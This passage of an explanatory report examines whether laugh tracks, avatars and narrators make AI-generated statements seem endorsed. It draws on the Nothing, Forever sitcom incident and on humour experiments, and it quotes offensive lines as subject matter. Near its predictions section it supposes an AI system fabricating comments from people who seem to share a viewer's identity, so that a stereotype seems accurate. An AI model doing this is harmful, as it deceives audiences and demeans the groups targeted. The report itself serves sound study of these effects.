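# How laugh tracks, avatars, narrators and character voices affect whether AI-generated statements seem endorsed

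## What is a presentation wrapper, and what does it mean for a statement to seem endorsed?

A presentation wrapper is anything added around a statement that leaves its wording unchanged, such as recorded laughter after a line, a cartoon body that speaks it, or a narrator's voice. AI software can now write a statement and also supply much of its wrapper, so the same words may reach one audience as plain text and another as a stand-up routine. Audiences may conclude from the wrapper that somebody approves of the statement, that such things are acceptable to say, or that the statement is less serious than it would look in print.

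The issue became practical in February 2023, when the streaming platform Twitch suspended *Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated sitcom that ran around the clock.

### The *Nothing, Forever* case

Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger, working as Mismatch Media, launched the show on 14 December 2022 as a parody of *Seinfeld*, the 1990s American sitcom. Four blocky figures chat in a New York apartment. Between scenes one of them, Larry Feinberg, performs stand-up in a club, as Jerry Seinfeld did in the original. In a Reddit post summarised by Cartoon Brew, Hartle said people had made only the artwork and the laugh track. Algorithms generated the dialogue, voices, camera cuts, movements and music. The dialogue came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models. In the week before the suspension, more than 8,000 people were usually watching at once, according to The Atlantic's *More Seinfeld Than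 Seinfeld Itself* (2023).

On the night of 5 February, Larry opened a set by saying that about 50 people were in the room and none of them was laughing. He asked for suggestions, then said he was thinking about a routine saying that being transgender is a mental illness, that all liberals are secretly gay and want to force their will on others, or that transgender people damage society. He said he would stop because no one was laughing, thanked the crowd and asked where everybody had gone.

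Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days soon afterwards. The company declined to discuss its reasons with The Washington Post, but sent the newspaper an excerpt from its rules against discrimination by gender and gender identity (*AI generated an endless ‘Seinfeld’ parody — until it made transphobic jokes*, 2023). One of the creators told the show's followers on Discord that the suspension was for what Larry had said, according to Vice's *AI-Generated 'Seinfeld' Show 'Nothing Forever' Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* (2023).

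A model outage and missing moderation tools both lay behind the broadcast, but the developers' first explanation treated them as a single failure. The team normally used Davinci, the most capable GPT-3 model. When Davinci had an outage that evening, they switched to Curie, a simpler model, which produced the offensive lines. The developers first said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but failed with Curie. The next morning they corrected this, saying they had mistakenly believed they were using the tools and had never put them in place, as Gizmodo reported in *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*. Hartle told The Washington Post that the team had assumed moderation was built into the models, an assumption that predated the outage. In a January interview, which Slashdot excerpted in *'Nothing, Forever' Is an Endless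 'Seinfeld' Episode Generated By AI*, Hartle had said that there was very little human moderation beyond GPT-3's own filters. The change of model may therefore explain why the text turned abusive that night, but Davinci's lines had also aired without OpenAI's moderation tools.

Hartle said the team was "super embarrassed" and that the generated content "in no way reflects the values or opinions of our staff". The show came back in March with a new cast. Larry's replacement, Leo Borges, opens each episode by writing a blog instead of telling jokes.

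Larry's set reportedly drew no laughter, although the show had a laugh track. In the transcript that Vice printed, Larry says twice that no one is laughing, but the transcript does not record the sound in the room, and a language model could have produced those lines whatever the soundtrack was doing. The A.V. Club's *That AI Seinfeld show has been given a Twitch suspension* described the "cold silence" of the club, and TheGamer also wrote that nobody was laughing, but journalists could have inferred this from Larry's complaint. The transcript does show that Larry complains about the silence before he proposes the offensive material, which makes the silence the premise of the bit. The Atlantic presented the silence as the crowd's response to the new jokes, but the order of the lines does not support that reading.

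Silence was also weak evidence of disapproval on this show. The Atlantic found no link between the laugh track and how funny the preceding line was. A question about a new restaurant could trigger it, and nonsense in Larry's stand-up sometimes got riotous laughter. TheGamer noticed that the laughter tended to come during the setup and not at the punchline. A regular viewer would have had little reason to take laughter or silence as anyone's opinion.

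### Animator, author and principal

Hartle's disavowal rests on a distinction between broadcasting words and endorsing them. The standard terms for this distinction come from the sociologist Goffman, who argued in *Forms of Talk* (1981) that the everyday word "speaker" covers several roles. The *animator* physically produces the utterance, like a "talking machine". The *author* chooses the sentiments and the wording. The *principal* is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In casual conversation, one person normally fills all three roles, and listeners assume this. Someone who reads a legal deposition aloud is only the animator.

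In these terms, to perceive endorsement is to believe that an utterance has a principal and to have some idea who it is.

Larry's set fits the scheme badly. The animator is easy to identify as the synthetic voice and moving figure. Curie composed the words, but Goffman's author also selects the sentiments, and it is doubtful whether a text predictor does that in the sense he meant. The creators were partly authors too. Habersberger told 404 Media, for *‘This…Is Horrible’*, that the team defines the characters and their personalities, and then has little say over what happens to them. The role of principal is the hardest to fill. Larry is a fictional character with no commitments outside the show, and Hartle and his colleagues refused the role. Hartle refused it on behalf of "our staff", and that capacity matters because Goffman's principal is always a person acting as something, such as a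 member, an office-holder or a company's representative. A viewer might accept that no employee of Mismatch Media holds these views and still feel that the show itself expressed them.

Larry said that he was thinking about doing a bit on the idea that being transgender is an illness, which is different from asserting it. Goffman observed that a speaker who says "I" places a figure inside the statement, and that verbs such as "think" or "wish" put some distance between that figure and what it avows. The A.V. Club saw that Larry's phrasing left room for a charitable reading, in which the set comments on lazy and bigoted stand-up, but put that reading aside because nobody can know a robot's intentions. An audience could consult a human comedian's earlier routines or interviews to decide whether the bigotry was the comedian's own or the target of the joke, but there was no such person behind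 Larry.

One proposal from academic publishing, O'Driscoll and McGreal's *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (2026), would fill the gap by letting several parties share each role. On their account, an AI system can do much of the composing while a human remains the principal, and a publisher with editorial control becomes an additional principal. Their example is a 2025 lecture in which the historian Rutger Bregman called a political figure the most openly corrupt president in American history. The BBC cut the phrase from the broadcast on legal advice. They argue that Bregman was the only principal until the BBC edited the recording and came to share the role. Mismatch Media chose the character, the club and the laugh track, so by the same reasoning it would have some share in what Larry said.

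O'Driscoll and McGreal's proposal is limited here because their human principal keeps that role by deciding which generated text to use and stand behind, and nobody made that decision about Larry's lines before they aired. Their argument also concerns who *ought* to answer for a text. Whom an audience takes to be the principal is an empirical question, and the answer may be different. A viewer can also blame the developers for leaving the text unscreened without believing that they agree with it.

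Telling people that a machine wrote the words does not necessarily show them whose position the words express. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) traces much of the trouble with AI text to missing signals. When a press secretary speaks from a podium with the presidential seal, the setting makes it plain that the words are other people's. When generative AI writes an ordinary email, readers assume that the sender wrote it. In 61.8% of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, the researchers found at least a potential case of what they call voice opacity, in which the text no longer reveals the stance of the person who sent it. The interviews are workers' accounts of their own practice, coded by a language model, and do not show what recipients believed. *Nothing, Forever* did have the signal that the emails lack, because its channel description disclosed that nearly everything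 on screen was machine-generated. Viewers who read it knew who the author was, in Goffman's sense, but were no closer to knowing the principal.

### Five outcomes that studies measure

"Did the laughter make it worse?" is too vague a question for an experiment. Researchers who study wrappers measure different things, and a result on one measure doesn't establish a result on the others. The sample questions below are illustrations based on Larry's set.

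| Outcome | Definition | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived endorsement | The audience's belief that someone approves of the statement | Does the show approve of what Larry said? |
| Normalisation | A change in what the audience thinks is acceptable to say or do | Would it be acceptable for a comedian to say this on stage? |
| Perceived harm | How offensive or damaging the audience judges the statement to be | How offensive was the remark? |
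| Credibility | How believable or authentic the message or its source seems | How believable is Larry's claim? |
| Persuasion | A measured change in the audience's own attitude or intention | What is your own view of transgender people, compared with that of viewers who did not see the set? |

A claim that a statement seems endorsed also needs to specify who seems to endorse it. Laughter after a line might suggest that the fictional crowd in the club approves, that other viewers do, or that the producers do, since they supplied the laugh track. A participant could think that the crowd approves but the producers don't, and asking only whether the remark "seemed approved of" wouldn't capture that difference.

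Normalisation, which changes what people think is acceptable to say, is also easy to confuse with persuasion, which changes their attitudes. Someone can leave a comedy show with the same opinion of transgender people as before, but now believe that jokes about them will be well received at work.

A presentation wrapper can lower a statement's credibility while raising its perceived endorsement. If one group reads Larry's claim about mental illness as plain text and another hears the cartoon comedian deliver it to loud laughter, the second group might find the claim less believable, since a comedian is a poor authority on psychiatry, but feel surer that other people approve of it. A researcher who had asked only about credibility would report that the comic wrapper made the statement safer. The case is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to check what researchers asked participants before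 interpreting the result.

### How an experiment isolates the wrapper

The broadcasts don't isolate the effect of the laughter. Larry's usual nonsense sometimes got laughter and his offensive set apparently got none, so a viewer who judged the two differently might have been reacting to the words or to the sound. The language model had also changed that evening.

To isolate the wrapper's effect, a researcher can prepare versions of one sentence that differ only in the wrapper and randomly assign participants to each version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, taste in comedy and other traits. If the groups' ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the wrapper is responsible.

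Testing a wrapper on a single sentence is rarely enough, because the same wrapper may act differently on different content. A viewer can conclude little about anyone's values from laughter after a remark about a restaurant, but might conclude more from laughter after a remark about transgender people. Researchers therefore often use a factorial design, which combines each wrapper with each type of statement. In the following example, which uses invented ratings, four groups of participants each see one version of a scene and rate their agreement with the sentence "the show approves of this" from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest).

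| Invented average ratings | Without laughter | With laughter | Added by laughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral line | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Offensive line | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Laughter adds 0.4 to the neutral line and 1.2 to the offensive one. Its extra effect on offensive lines is the difference between those two figures:

(4.4 − 3.2) − (3.4 − 3.0) = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

Statisticians call this an interaction. Without the neutral line, a researcher would have attributed the whole 1.2 increase to a specific effect of laughter on offensive speech, when laughter adds a third of that to any line. Comparing the offensive line with laughter to the neutral line without it would be even more misleading. That gap is 1.4, which includes 0.2 unrelated to laughter, because participants rated the offensive line slightly higher even in silence.

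Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences. Suppose each group has 100 people and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 (both figures again invented). The standard error of a difference between two groups is 1.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.21. The interaction combines four averages, each with its own error, so its standard error is larger, at 1.5 × √(4/100), or 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the extra effect would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. Researchers could conclude with some confidence that laughter has a larger effect on ratings of the offensive line, but they would have only a rough estimate of how much larger. A study half that size could easily miss the effect.

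Even when the words stay the same, changing the wrapper can also change other things. Laughter makes a scene longer, so the silent version needs a pause of the same length. A voice adds emphasis and tone that the printed sentence lacks. A wrapper can even change what kind of statement the audience thinks it is hearing. One viewer, writing on a site of the Allard School of Law, watched ten minutes of *Nothing, Forever* and most of the time could not tell whether a line was meant as a joke until the laugh track played. If laughter raises ratings of approval, the reason may be that people hear a crowd approving, or that they only then realise the line was a joke. A third version, with no laughter but a caption marking the line as a joke, would help separate the two explanations.

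### When results from human-made media carry over

Most of the evidence on wrappers comes from media that people wrote and performed. Whether it applies to AI output depends first on what the audience believes about the source. Viewers who think human writers wrote a generated clip should respond to it much as they would to human work, so the older findings are a reasonable guide to their reactions. Viewers who know that a model wrote the lines may respond differently, for reasons the sitcom illustrates.

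On a conventional sitcom, someone decides where the laughter goes, so its placement is a clue to what the makers find funny. A viewer who has heard a laugh track play after an ordinary question about a restaurant may stop treating it as a clue. For a result on recorded laughter to apply to generated characters, the audience has to assume that someone placed the laughter on purpose, or respond to the sound without thinking about where it came from. The audience also has to attribute the approval to someone. If an experiment finds that laughter makes a human comedian seem to approve of a remark, the same laughter around a generated character might make the company seem to approve, or the other viewers, or no one. The experiment must also have measured whether laughter makes a statement seem endorsed, which is a different outcome from whether it makes jokes funnier.

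Researchers can test whether the human evidence carries over to AI by adding one more factor to the design above. They tell half the participants that a person wrote the lines and the other half that an AI system did, which makes eight groups instead of four, and keep the wording identical. The human evidence carries over for that wrapper and that question if laughter's extra effect on the offensive line is about 0.8 in each half, but not if it is 0.8 for the human writer and close to zero for the AI.

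## Does a laugh track make a statement seem approved?

A listener can learn from laughter after a line that the speaker meant it as a joke and that other people accept it. Laugh tracks were originally meant to mark jokes, because radio audiences did not always realise they were hearing comedy, according to researchers quoted in Chortle's *Official* (2019). Sophie Scott, the neuroscientist who led their study, said listeners learn "not only that it's funny but that it's OK to laugh", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Laugh Tracks Make Bad Jokes Funnier, According to Science*.

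A listener can conclude from a laugh track that a statement is meant to be funny without concluding that anyone approves of it. Experiments on canned laughter have mostly measured how funny people find the material, and they show that laughter often makes weak jokes seem somewhat funnier. The evidence that it also makes a statement seem approved is indirect, and much of it comes from studies that used other audience reactions instead of laughter.

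### How much funnier laughter makes a joke

For the 2019 study, Ceci Cai, Scott and colleagues at University College London had a professional comedian record 40 deliberately bad "dad jokes". They followed each punchline with either posed laughter, which volunteers had faked, or spontaneous laughter, recorded while people watched funny videos. According to Popular Science's *Laugh tracks trick our brains into thinking dad jokes are funny*, half the jokes came with each kind, and 48 neurotypical and 24 autistic adults rated them from 1 to 7. Posed laughter raised the scores by about 10% and spontaneous laughter by 15 to 20%. A joke that scored 2.5 without laughter would score about 2.75 with posed laughter and 2.9 to 3.0 with spontaneous laughter, still well below the scale's midpoint of 4. The autistic adults found all the jokes funnier than the neurotypical adults did, but laughter affected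 the two groups similarly.

Those percentages are less certain than they look, because the scores without laughter came from a separate group of 20 students. Some of the rise could be because those students judged more harshly. The comparison between posed and spontaneous laughter is more reliable, since the same participants heard both.

Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025), in *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, avoided this problem by having the same 41 people rate jokes with and without laughter. After each punchline, participants saw a three-second video of someone either laughing or keeping a neutral face. On a five-point scale, jokes averaged 2.41 after the laughing face and 2.07 after the neutral one, a difference of 16%. The gap was almost the same (2.25 against 1.93) when the researchers asked participants to suppress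 their own expressions. However, a neutral face may suggest that the joke has failed, so part of the difference could come from the neutral face lowering ratings rather than the laughter raising them.

Laughter seems to help weak material more than good material. *Canned Emotions. Effects of Genre and Audience Reaction on Emotions* (Baranowski, Teichmann and Hecht, 2017) reviews the earlier experiments. In 1974, Nosanchuk and Lightstone played people funny anecdotes, half of them with laughter that seemed to come from students in nearby booths. The laughter made the weaker anecdotes funnier but did nothing for the ones that were already funny. In 2009, Lieberman and colleagues tested four episodes of the American sitcom *The Andy Griffith Show*. The laugh track made no difference to three of them and harmed the fourth, which was funnier and more enjoyable than the rest. However, Chapman reported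 in 1973 that even with ordinary jokes, a laugh track made people laugh more and for longer without making them rate the jokes as significantly funnier.

Baranowski and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 30 psychology students watched 27 clips from comedies, scary films and neutral scenes. The clips had recorded laughter, recorded screams or no added sound. Laughter raised amusement by 0.46 standard deviations across all the clips but by less than 0.01 for the comedies. This fits the older pattern, although the variation between genres was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

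In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the recordings with two trained helpers who sat on either side of the participant and posed as fellow volunteers. Their laughter did make the comedies more amusing, by 0.63 standard deviations. It was less intense than the recorded laughter, so volume is unlikely to explain why it worked better. People sitting beside the participant may be a more convincing audience than a recording.

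### Why it matters who is laughing

Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005), in *It's not funny if they're laughing*, predicted that canned laughter would influence listeners only if they believed it came from their own group. They played participants a humorous recording with or without laughter. Some of those who heard laughter believed it came from fellow students, and others believed it came from members of a political party they did not identify with. Participants laughed and smiled more, laughed for longer and rated the material more favourably when they believed fellow students were laughing than when they believed the laughter came from the party members or heard no laughter. This suggests that the response to canned laughter is not purely a reflex to the sound, since a reflex should not depend on who is laughing.

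Baranowski and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Lawson and colleagues told some participants that an audience's laughter was live and others that it was pre-recorded. Those who thought it was pre-recorded were less influenced by it when they evaluated the humour. Lawson's explanation was that people treat only a live reaction as an authentic evaluation of the material, and so as a reliable guide to whether it is funny.

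These two experiments suggest that laughter influences listeners when they treat it as the real opinion of people like themselves. But anonymous laughter also raised amusement in the film-clip experiment with recordings, where the researchers told participants only that some clips would have additional sound. People may assume that an unidentified crowd resembles them unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Alternatively, amusement may be partly a reflex, which the crowd's identity can strengthen or weaken. No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations.

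The sound of a laugh track alone may not reveal who is in the crowd. According to Scimex's *People can tell if you're in with the cool kids*, Dutch and Japanese listeners could tell from recorded laughs whether the person laughing belonged to their own cultural group, even when the laugh was fake. But Stewart, Dye and Senior (2024) write in *Laughter and effective presidential leadership* that the laughter of a whole crowd does not appear to have features that distinguish one social group from another. Viewers therefore have to guess who is laughing from the setting, or rely on what the programme's makers reveal about the audience.

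### Does funnier mean approved?

People can laugh at a remark without agreeing with it. Cai told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that when she is out with friends, she mostly laughs when they do, to show that she understands what is going on. Mitschke and colleagues point out that people also laugh from embarrassment or derision. A crowd that laughs at a bigoted comedian may share his view, enjoy the wordplay or think he is a fool.

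Some evidence suggests that listeners try to work out why other people are laughing. In *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter*, Cai, Lavan and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic adults while they heard a comedian read funny words. Each word was followed by spontaneous laughter, the controlled laughter that people use in conversation, or a meaningless noise made from distorted human sounds. In the non-autistic adults, conversational laughter produced more activity than spontaneous laughter in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning about other people's minds. The researchers suggest that these listeners were looking for the reason behind the laughter. A scan cannot show what reason they settled on, and participants rated only how funny the words were. Those ratings barely differed, at 3.34 out of 7 with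 spontaneous laughter and 3.27 with conversational laughter.

Press accounts of the 2019 joke study also mention only ratings of funniness, and the study's jokes were a poor test of approval anyway. Chortle reported that the team chose puns and wordplay over punchlines that "rely on interpretation of intentions or social rules". That made sense for comparing autistic and neurotypical adults, but approval is about social rules. One of the 40 jokes was a pun on an Asian man's name. If laughter had made that joke seem less offensive, a funniness rating would not have shown it.

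Baranowski and colleagues came a little closer to measuring approval by asking participants how far they agreed that they liked the clip and would like to see the rest of the film. Recorded laughter made clips more amusing without making people like them more. When the helpers laughed in person, both amusement and liking rose. So people don't always like a clip more when they find it more amusing, although an experiment with 30 people could easily have missed a small change in liking. Participants were also rating their own taste, not whether anyone else approved of the clip.

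In a third experiment, the same researchers tested explicit opinions, which leave much less room for interpretation than laughter does. Twenty participants rated comedies and scary films aloud after hearing three helpers do so. Participants' ratings shifted by about two points on a scale from 0 to 8 when the helpers praised unfunny comedies and dismissed funny ones, and by less than 0.3 when the helpers gave ordinary ratings. Participants spoke last and in front of the others, so some may have gone along with the group without changing their minds.

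Audience laughter can also make a speaker more appealing to viewers. Stewart and colleagues edited the audience's laughter out of a critical five-minute CBS news story about Ronald Reagan from the 1984 presidential campaign. Removing strong laughter made him seem less warm but no less competent. In a second experiment, with older participants, removing laughter did not change judgements of his charisma, but viewers felt angrier after watching the version without it. The researchers did not report whether viewers thought the crowd agreed with Reagan's positions, and viewers may like a warm speaker's remark without taking it as a statement of policy.

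### Audience reactions to jokes that belittle a group

Disparagement humour is a better test of approval than puns, but researchers who study it have tended to vary signs of the audience's opinion other than laugh tracks.

Argüello Gutiérrez, Carretero-Dios and colleagues (2018), in *It's funny if the group says so*, showed 195 participants either neutral humour or humour that disparaged their own group, along with a group norm that either favoured or rejected laughing at it. Participants gave higher funniness ratings overall when the norm favoured laughing. They rated the two kinds of humour differently when the norm rejected laughing, but the difference was not statistically significant when the norm favoured it. The favourable norm also made participants who saw the disparaging humour more willing to accept its stereotypes as realistic and representative of their group.

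In this last result, participants treated other people's approval of a joke as some evidence that its picture of the group was accurate. In this report's terms, that is closer to persuasion than to perceived endorsement. Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for laugh tracks. The researchers supplied the norm directly, whereas someone who hears laughter has to infer one. The participants also belonged to the group that the jokes mocked, so their own group's view may have mattered to them more than a stranger's would.

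Thomas, McGarty and colleagues (2020), in *‘That’s Not Funny!’ Standing Up Against Disparaging Humor*, came closest to testing an artificial audience. They built a fake video-sharing site and asked about 95 people in Australia to rate and comment on its clips. One clip relied on stereotypes of gay people as superficial or obsessed with fashion. Depending on the version of the page, invented users reacted to the clip with anger, with amusement or not at all.

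Angry reactions made participants more likely to object to the clip as prejudiced, but amused reactions had no effect on whether they objected, possibly because visitors to a humour site already assume that others find the clips funny and learn little from a few amused comments. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Thomas wrote that participants who saw amused reactions tended to leave comments supporting the clip's entertainment value. The amused reactions may therefore have influenced what participants wrote without changing how willing they were to object.

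A later experiment by the same team, with 220 participants, compared a disparaging joke with a non-humorous remark about the same group. Participants found the joke more amusing and resisted confrontation over it more strongly. If laughter helps a listener recognise that an ambiguous remark is a joke, it could make the remark harder to challenge even when the listener infers nothing about what the crowd believes. Prejudiced norm theory, which holds that jokes make prejudice seem acceptable, claims more than this result shows.

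The reaction of a joke's target can matter too. In the study *Don't laugh it off*, participants watched videos of a man telling sexist jokes to a woman who responded with amusement, offence, ambiguity or silent disapproval. Her response changed how viewers saw both of them, and the results suggested that silent disapproval could be effective in making the man look bad. With a laugh track, listeners cannot tell whether any of the laughter comes from members of the group that the joke mocks, whose laughter would presumably count for more than other people's.

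The University of Queensland's *It's only funny... if we say it* (2019) describes research in which Michael Thai and his colleagues asked participants how funny, offensive and acceptable they found jokes about a group. Participants found a joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the teller belonged to the group. Recorded laughter may not affect all three ratings in the same way, because it gives the audience no information about the speaker's intentions, whereas the speaker's identity does.

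The table lists the main experiments by what the researchers varied and measured.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Approval or offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Scott and colleagues (2019) | Posed or spontaneous laughter | Funniness | No |
| Platow and colleagues | Laughter from own group, other group or nobody | Ratings of the humour; participants' laughter and smiles | No |
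| Mitschke and colleagues | Laughing or neutral face | Funniness; facial muscle activity | No |
| Baranowski and colleagues | Recorded laughter, laughter in person, spoken ratings | Mainly amusement and fear; liking in two experiments | Own liking only |
| Stewart and colleagues | Laughter kept or removed | Impressions of the speaker; viewers' emotions | Of the speaker only |
| Argüello Gutiérrez and colleagues | Group norm for or against laughing | Funniness; acceptance of stereotypes | Indirectly |
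| Thomas and colleagues | Invented reactions from other users | Ratings, comments and confrontation | Yes, through behaviour |
| Thai and colleagues | Whether the joke-teller belonged to the mocked group | Funniness, offence and acceptability | Yes, but without laughter |

### What this predicts for AI-generated content

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding laughter, applause or simulated audience reactions to AI-generated content makes it seem approved. Any prediction has to be based on the studies of human-made material.

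The safest prediction is that laughter after a weak AI-written joke will make people rate it slightly funnier, perhaps by the 10 to 20% that Scott's team found, and more if the laughter sounds spontaneous. A strong joke's rating should rise less or not at all.

Whether laughter makes an offensive line seem approved should depend on who viewers think is laughing. Software can generate a crowd that never existed, or play recorded laughter regardless of the joke, as happened on *Nothing, Forever*. Viewers who know this have no group whose values they can compare with their own. Platow and colleagues' results suggest that such laughter would have little effect on them, and so does Lawson's finding that people give less weight to laughter they believe is pre-recorded. The laughter might still increase amusement somewhat, since anonymous recordings did so in the film-clip experiment. It should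 be less likely to increase perceived endorsement, because viewers who think the crowd is fake can attribute the approval only to whoever added the laughter.

The case is different when viewers mistake an artificial audience for a real one. The users on the fake video site were invented, but their anger changed how participants responded. To give participants something in common with these users, Thomas and colleagues had told them that the users were also testing the site. An AI system could likewise invent comments and attribute them to people of the viewer's age, town or politics. If people respond to such comments as they did to the group norm in the 2018 study, a stereotype could seem more accurate to them when a crowd that appears to share their identity enjoys a demeaning joke based on it.

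The stronger effect of anger also suggests that a laugh track may matter partly because it replaces signs of disapproval. A live audience can groan, boo or fall silent at an offensive line, which may encourage a viewer to object. Adding laughter to every line removes those reactions. An experiment on AI comedy that compared laughter only with silence would miss this effect, so it would also need a version in which the audience audibly disapproves.

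Researchers could test whether group membership matters by playing everyone the same recording of laughter and varying only its description. They would tell some participants that the laughter came from people like them, others that it came from a group they do not identify with, and others that software had generated it.

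## Do jokes make prejudice seem more acceptable?

A sexist or racist joke may suggest to listeners that the people around them tolerate prejudice, even if nobody laughs. The psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson developed this idea into prejudiced norm theory in their 2004 paper *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*. The theory predicts that disparaging jokes make prejudiced listeners think others will tolerate discrimination, but not that the jokes make anyone more prejudiced.

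Experiments by Ford and his colleagues support the theory, mainly for men who already held sexist attitudes. The claim that sexist jokes make such men more willing to commit rape now looks doubtful, because two larger replications in 2023 found no such effect.

### Prejudiced norm theory step by step

Suppose a man jokes to his colleagues that women belong in the kitchen. By joking, he invites them to stop listening critically. A colleague who accepts enters what the theory calls a humour mindset and does not weigh the remark as a claim about women.

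The joke also implies that making light of sexism is fine in this office. According to Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues in *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* (2013), a colleague who takes the joke in fun tacitly agrees with that message. Anyone who finds it offensive rejects the message along with the joke. People with sexist attitudes are more likely to take the joke in fun, so they are also more likely to conclude that the office tolerates sexism.

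Highly prejudiced people are more likely to act on their prejudice after hearing sexist jokes. In *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor* (2010), Woodzicka and Ford explain that these people tend to restrain themselves because they fear disapproval, so their restraint weakens when a joke suggests that nobody will disapprove. People who personally reject sexism still have their own convictions to restrain them. Writing in The Conversation, Ford compared social norms to a rubber band around acceptable behaviour. Sexist humour stretches the band, and sexist men then feel free to do things that would normally fall outside it.

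The theory does not apply equally to every target. Ford reported that disparaging jokes increased discrimination against Muslims and gay men but not against terrorists or racists. His explanation is that society's attitudes to Muslims and gay men are still shifting, so people look to their surroundings for cues about whether they may express prejudice. Speaking badly of terrorists is already acceptable, so people don't need such cues.

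A colleague who hears a sexist joke in the office may decide that the man telling it was only joking and still conclude that nobody there would object to a sexist remark. The theory describes this apparent approval by the group, which can exist even if the speaker doesn't seem to mean what he said.

### Experiments on sexist jokes

In one of the three experiments in Ford's *Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events* (2000), men and women read sexist jokes, neutral jokes or serious sexist statements, and then a story in which a male supervisor patronised a new female employee. Participants high in hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, tolerated the supervisor's behaviour more after the sexist jokes than after the neutral jokes or the serious statements. The effect weakened when Ford told participants to interpret the jokes as they would a serious message, which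 supports the idea that it depends partly on people not taking the jokes seriously.

The setting can encourage that mindset too. In *The role of context in the interpretation of sexist humor*, 118 women and 84 men rated jokes while imagining themselves in a comedy club, an office or a neutral place. Sexist jokes seemed less offensive in the imagined club and more offensive in the office. The study directly tested the effect of setting, but it measured perceived harm, not what participants thought others would tolerate. Larry Feinberg delivered his routine on *Nothing, Forever* in a cartoon comedy club, so the backdrop alone may have made it seem milder to some viewers.

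In *Effects of exposure to sexist humor on perceptions of normative tolerance*, Ford, Wentzel and Lorion (2001) measured how tolerant men thought other people would be of sexist remarks. They asked men to imagine being managers who had made such remarks to a new female employee. Men high in hostile sexism expected to feel less bad about themselves if they had first read sexist jokes than if they had read neutral jokes or serious sexist statements. These men also thought the other people in the situation would be more tolerant of the remarks, and this belief statistically accounted for their expecting to feel less bad. The jokes did not make the men's stereotypes of women more or less favourable, whatever their level of hostile sexism.

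In 2008, Ford and three former graduate students studied decisions about money in two experiments with men, according to a university press release on Newswise. In the first, the men imagined belonging to a work group, read sexist jokes, serious sexist statements or neutral jokes, and said how much they would donate to a women's organisation. Men who were more sexist offered less, but only after reading the sexist jokes. In the second, the men watched sexist or non-sexist comedy sketches and then divided funding cuts among student organisations. After the sexist sketches, men higher in hostile sexism cut more from the women's organisation than from the others, and they believed that the other participants would approve.

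The second experiment shows more clearly than the first that perceived approval and discrimination go together, but it did not include serious sexist material for comparison, so the sketches' sexism could have produced the result without their humour. The researchers also measured what the men thought others would approve of, rather than assigning these beliefs at random. A man who already wanted to cut the women's budget might have assumed that other men felt the same way.

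The clearest comparison between jokes and serious statements comes from a 2013 experiment by Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues. They asked 80 men, recruited online, to imagine watching the staff of a local newspaper exchange sexist jokes, neutral jokes or serious statements conveying the same ideas as the sexist jokes. The men then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "relations between men and women are fair". After the sexist jokes, men higher in hostile sexism tended to agree more (a standardised slope of 0.66), but hostile sexism had almost no association with agreement after the serious statements (−0.01) or the neutral jokes (0.08).

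However, the serious statements came with a note that they reflected each speaker's actual beliefs, so the two versions differed in sincerity as well as humour. In Goffman's terms, the serious statements had definite principals and the jokes did not. The result is also slightly awkward for the theory, because colleagues who openly hold sexist beliefs should be better evidence of a tolerant office than colleagues who joke. Ford and colleagues argue that men who read the serious statements censored themselves and followed non-sexist norms. They did not test this, because the experiment did not measure what participants thought the newspaper staff would tolerate. The groups were also small, averaging 27 men each.

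Researchers cannot easily tell from a questionnaire whether a joke has released existing prejudice or created new prejudice. A man who agrees more strongly that gender relations are fair after reading sexist jokes may be admitting to an opinion he already held, or he may have changed his mind. Ford, Richardson and Petit (2015) reviewed the research in *Disparagement humor and prejudice* and concluded that disparaging humour releases existing prejudice and does not give people a more negative view of the targeted group. However, Wright and colleagues reported in 2018 that sitcoms containing sexist humour increased viewers' endorsement of sexist beliefs.

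### The failed replications and the Bayes factor of 0.04

In 2013, Manuela Thomae and Tendayi Viki reported that sexist jokes increased "rape proclivity" among men high in hostile sexism. They asked 107 men to read five date-rape scenarios and say whether they would have done what the man in each one did. Other researchers treated the result as support for prejudiced norm theory.

Thomae later helped retest her finding in two replications with 268 and 262 men, reported in *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023). For both, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In each replication, one group read four sexist jokes and one neutral joke, and the other read four neutral jokes and one sexist joke. Average rape proclivity scores were almost identical after the mainly sexist and mainly neutral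 sets, at 2.36 and 2.40 in the first replication and 2.08 and 2.03 in the second.

The main test was whether the sexist jokes had a larger effect on men who were higher in hostile sexism. A positive interaction would mean that they did. The original estimate was 0.09, but the replications produced −0.12 and −0.04. McLatchie and Thomae then combined all three studies and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

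Bayes factor = probability of the data if the effect exists ÷ probability of the data if it does not = 0.04

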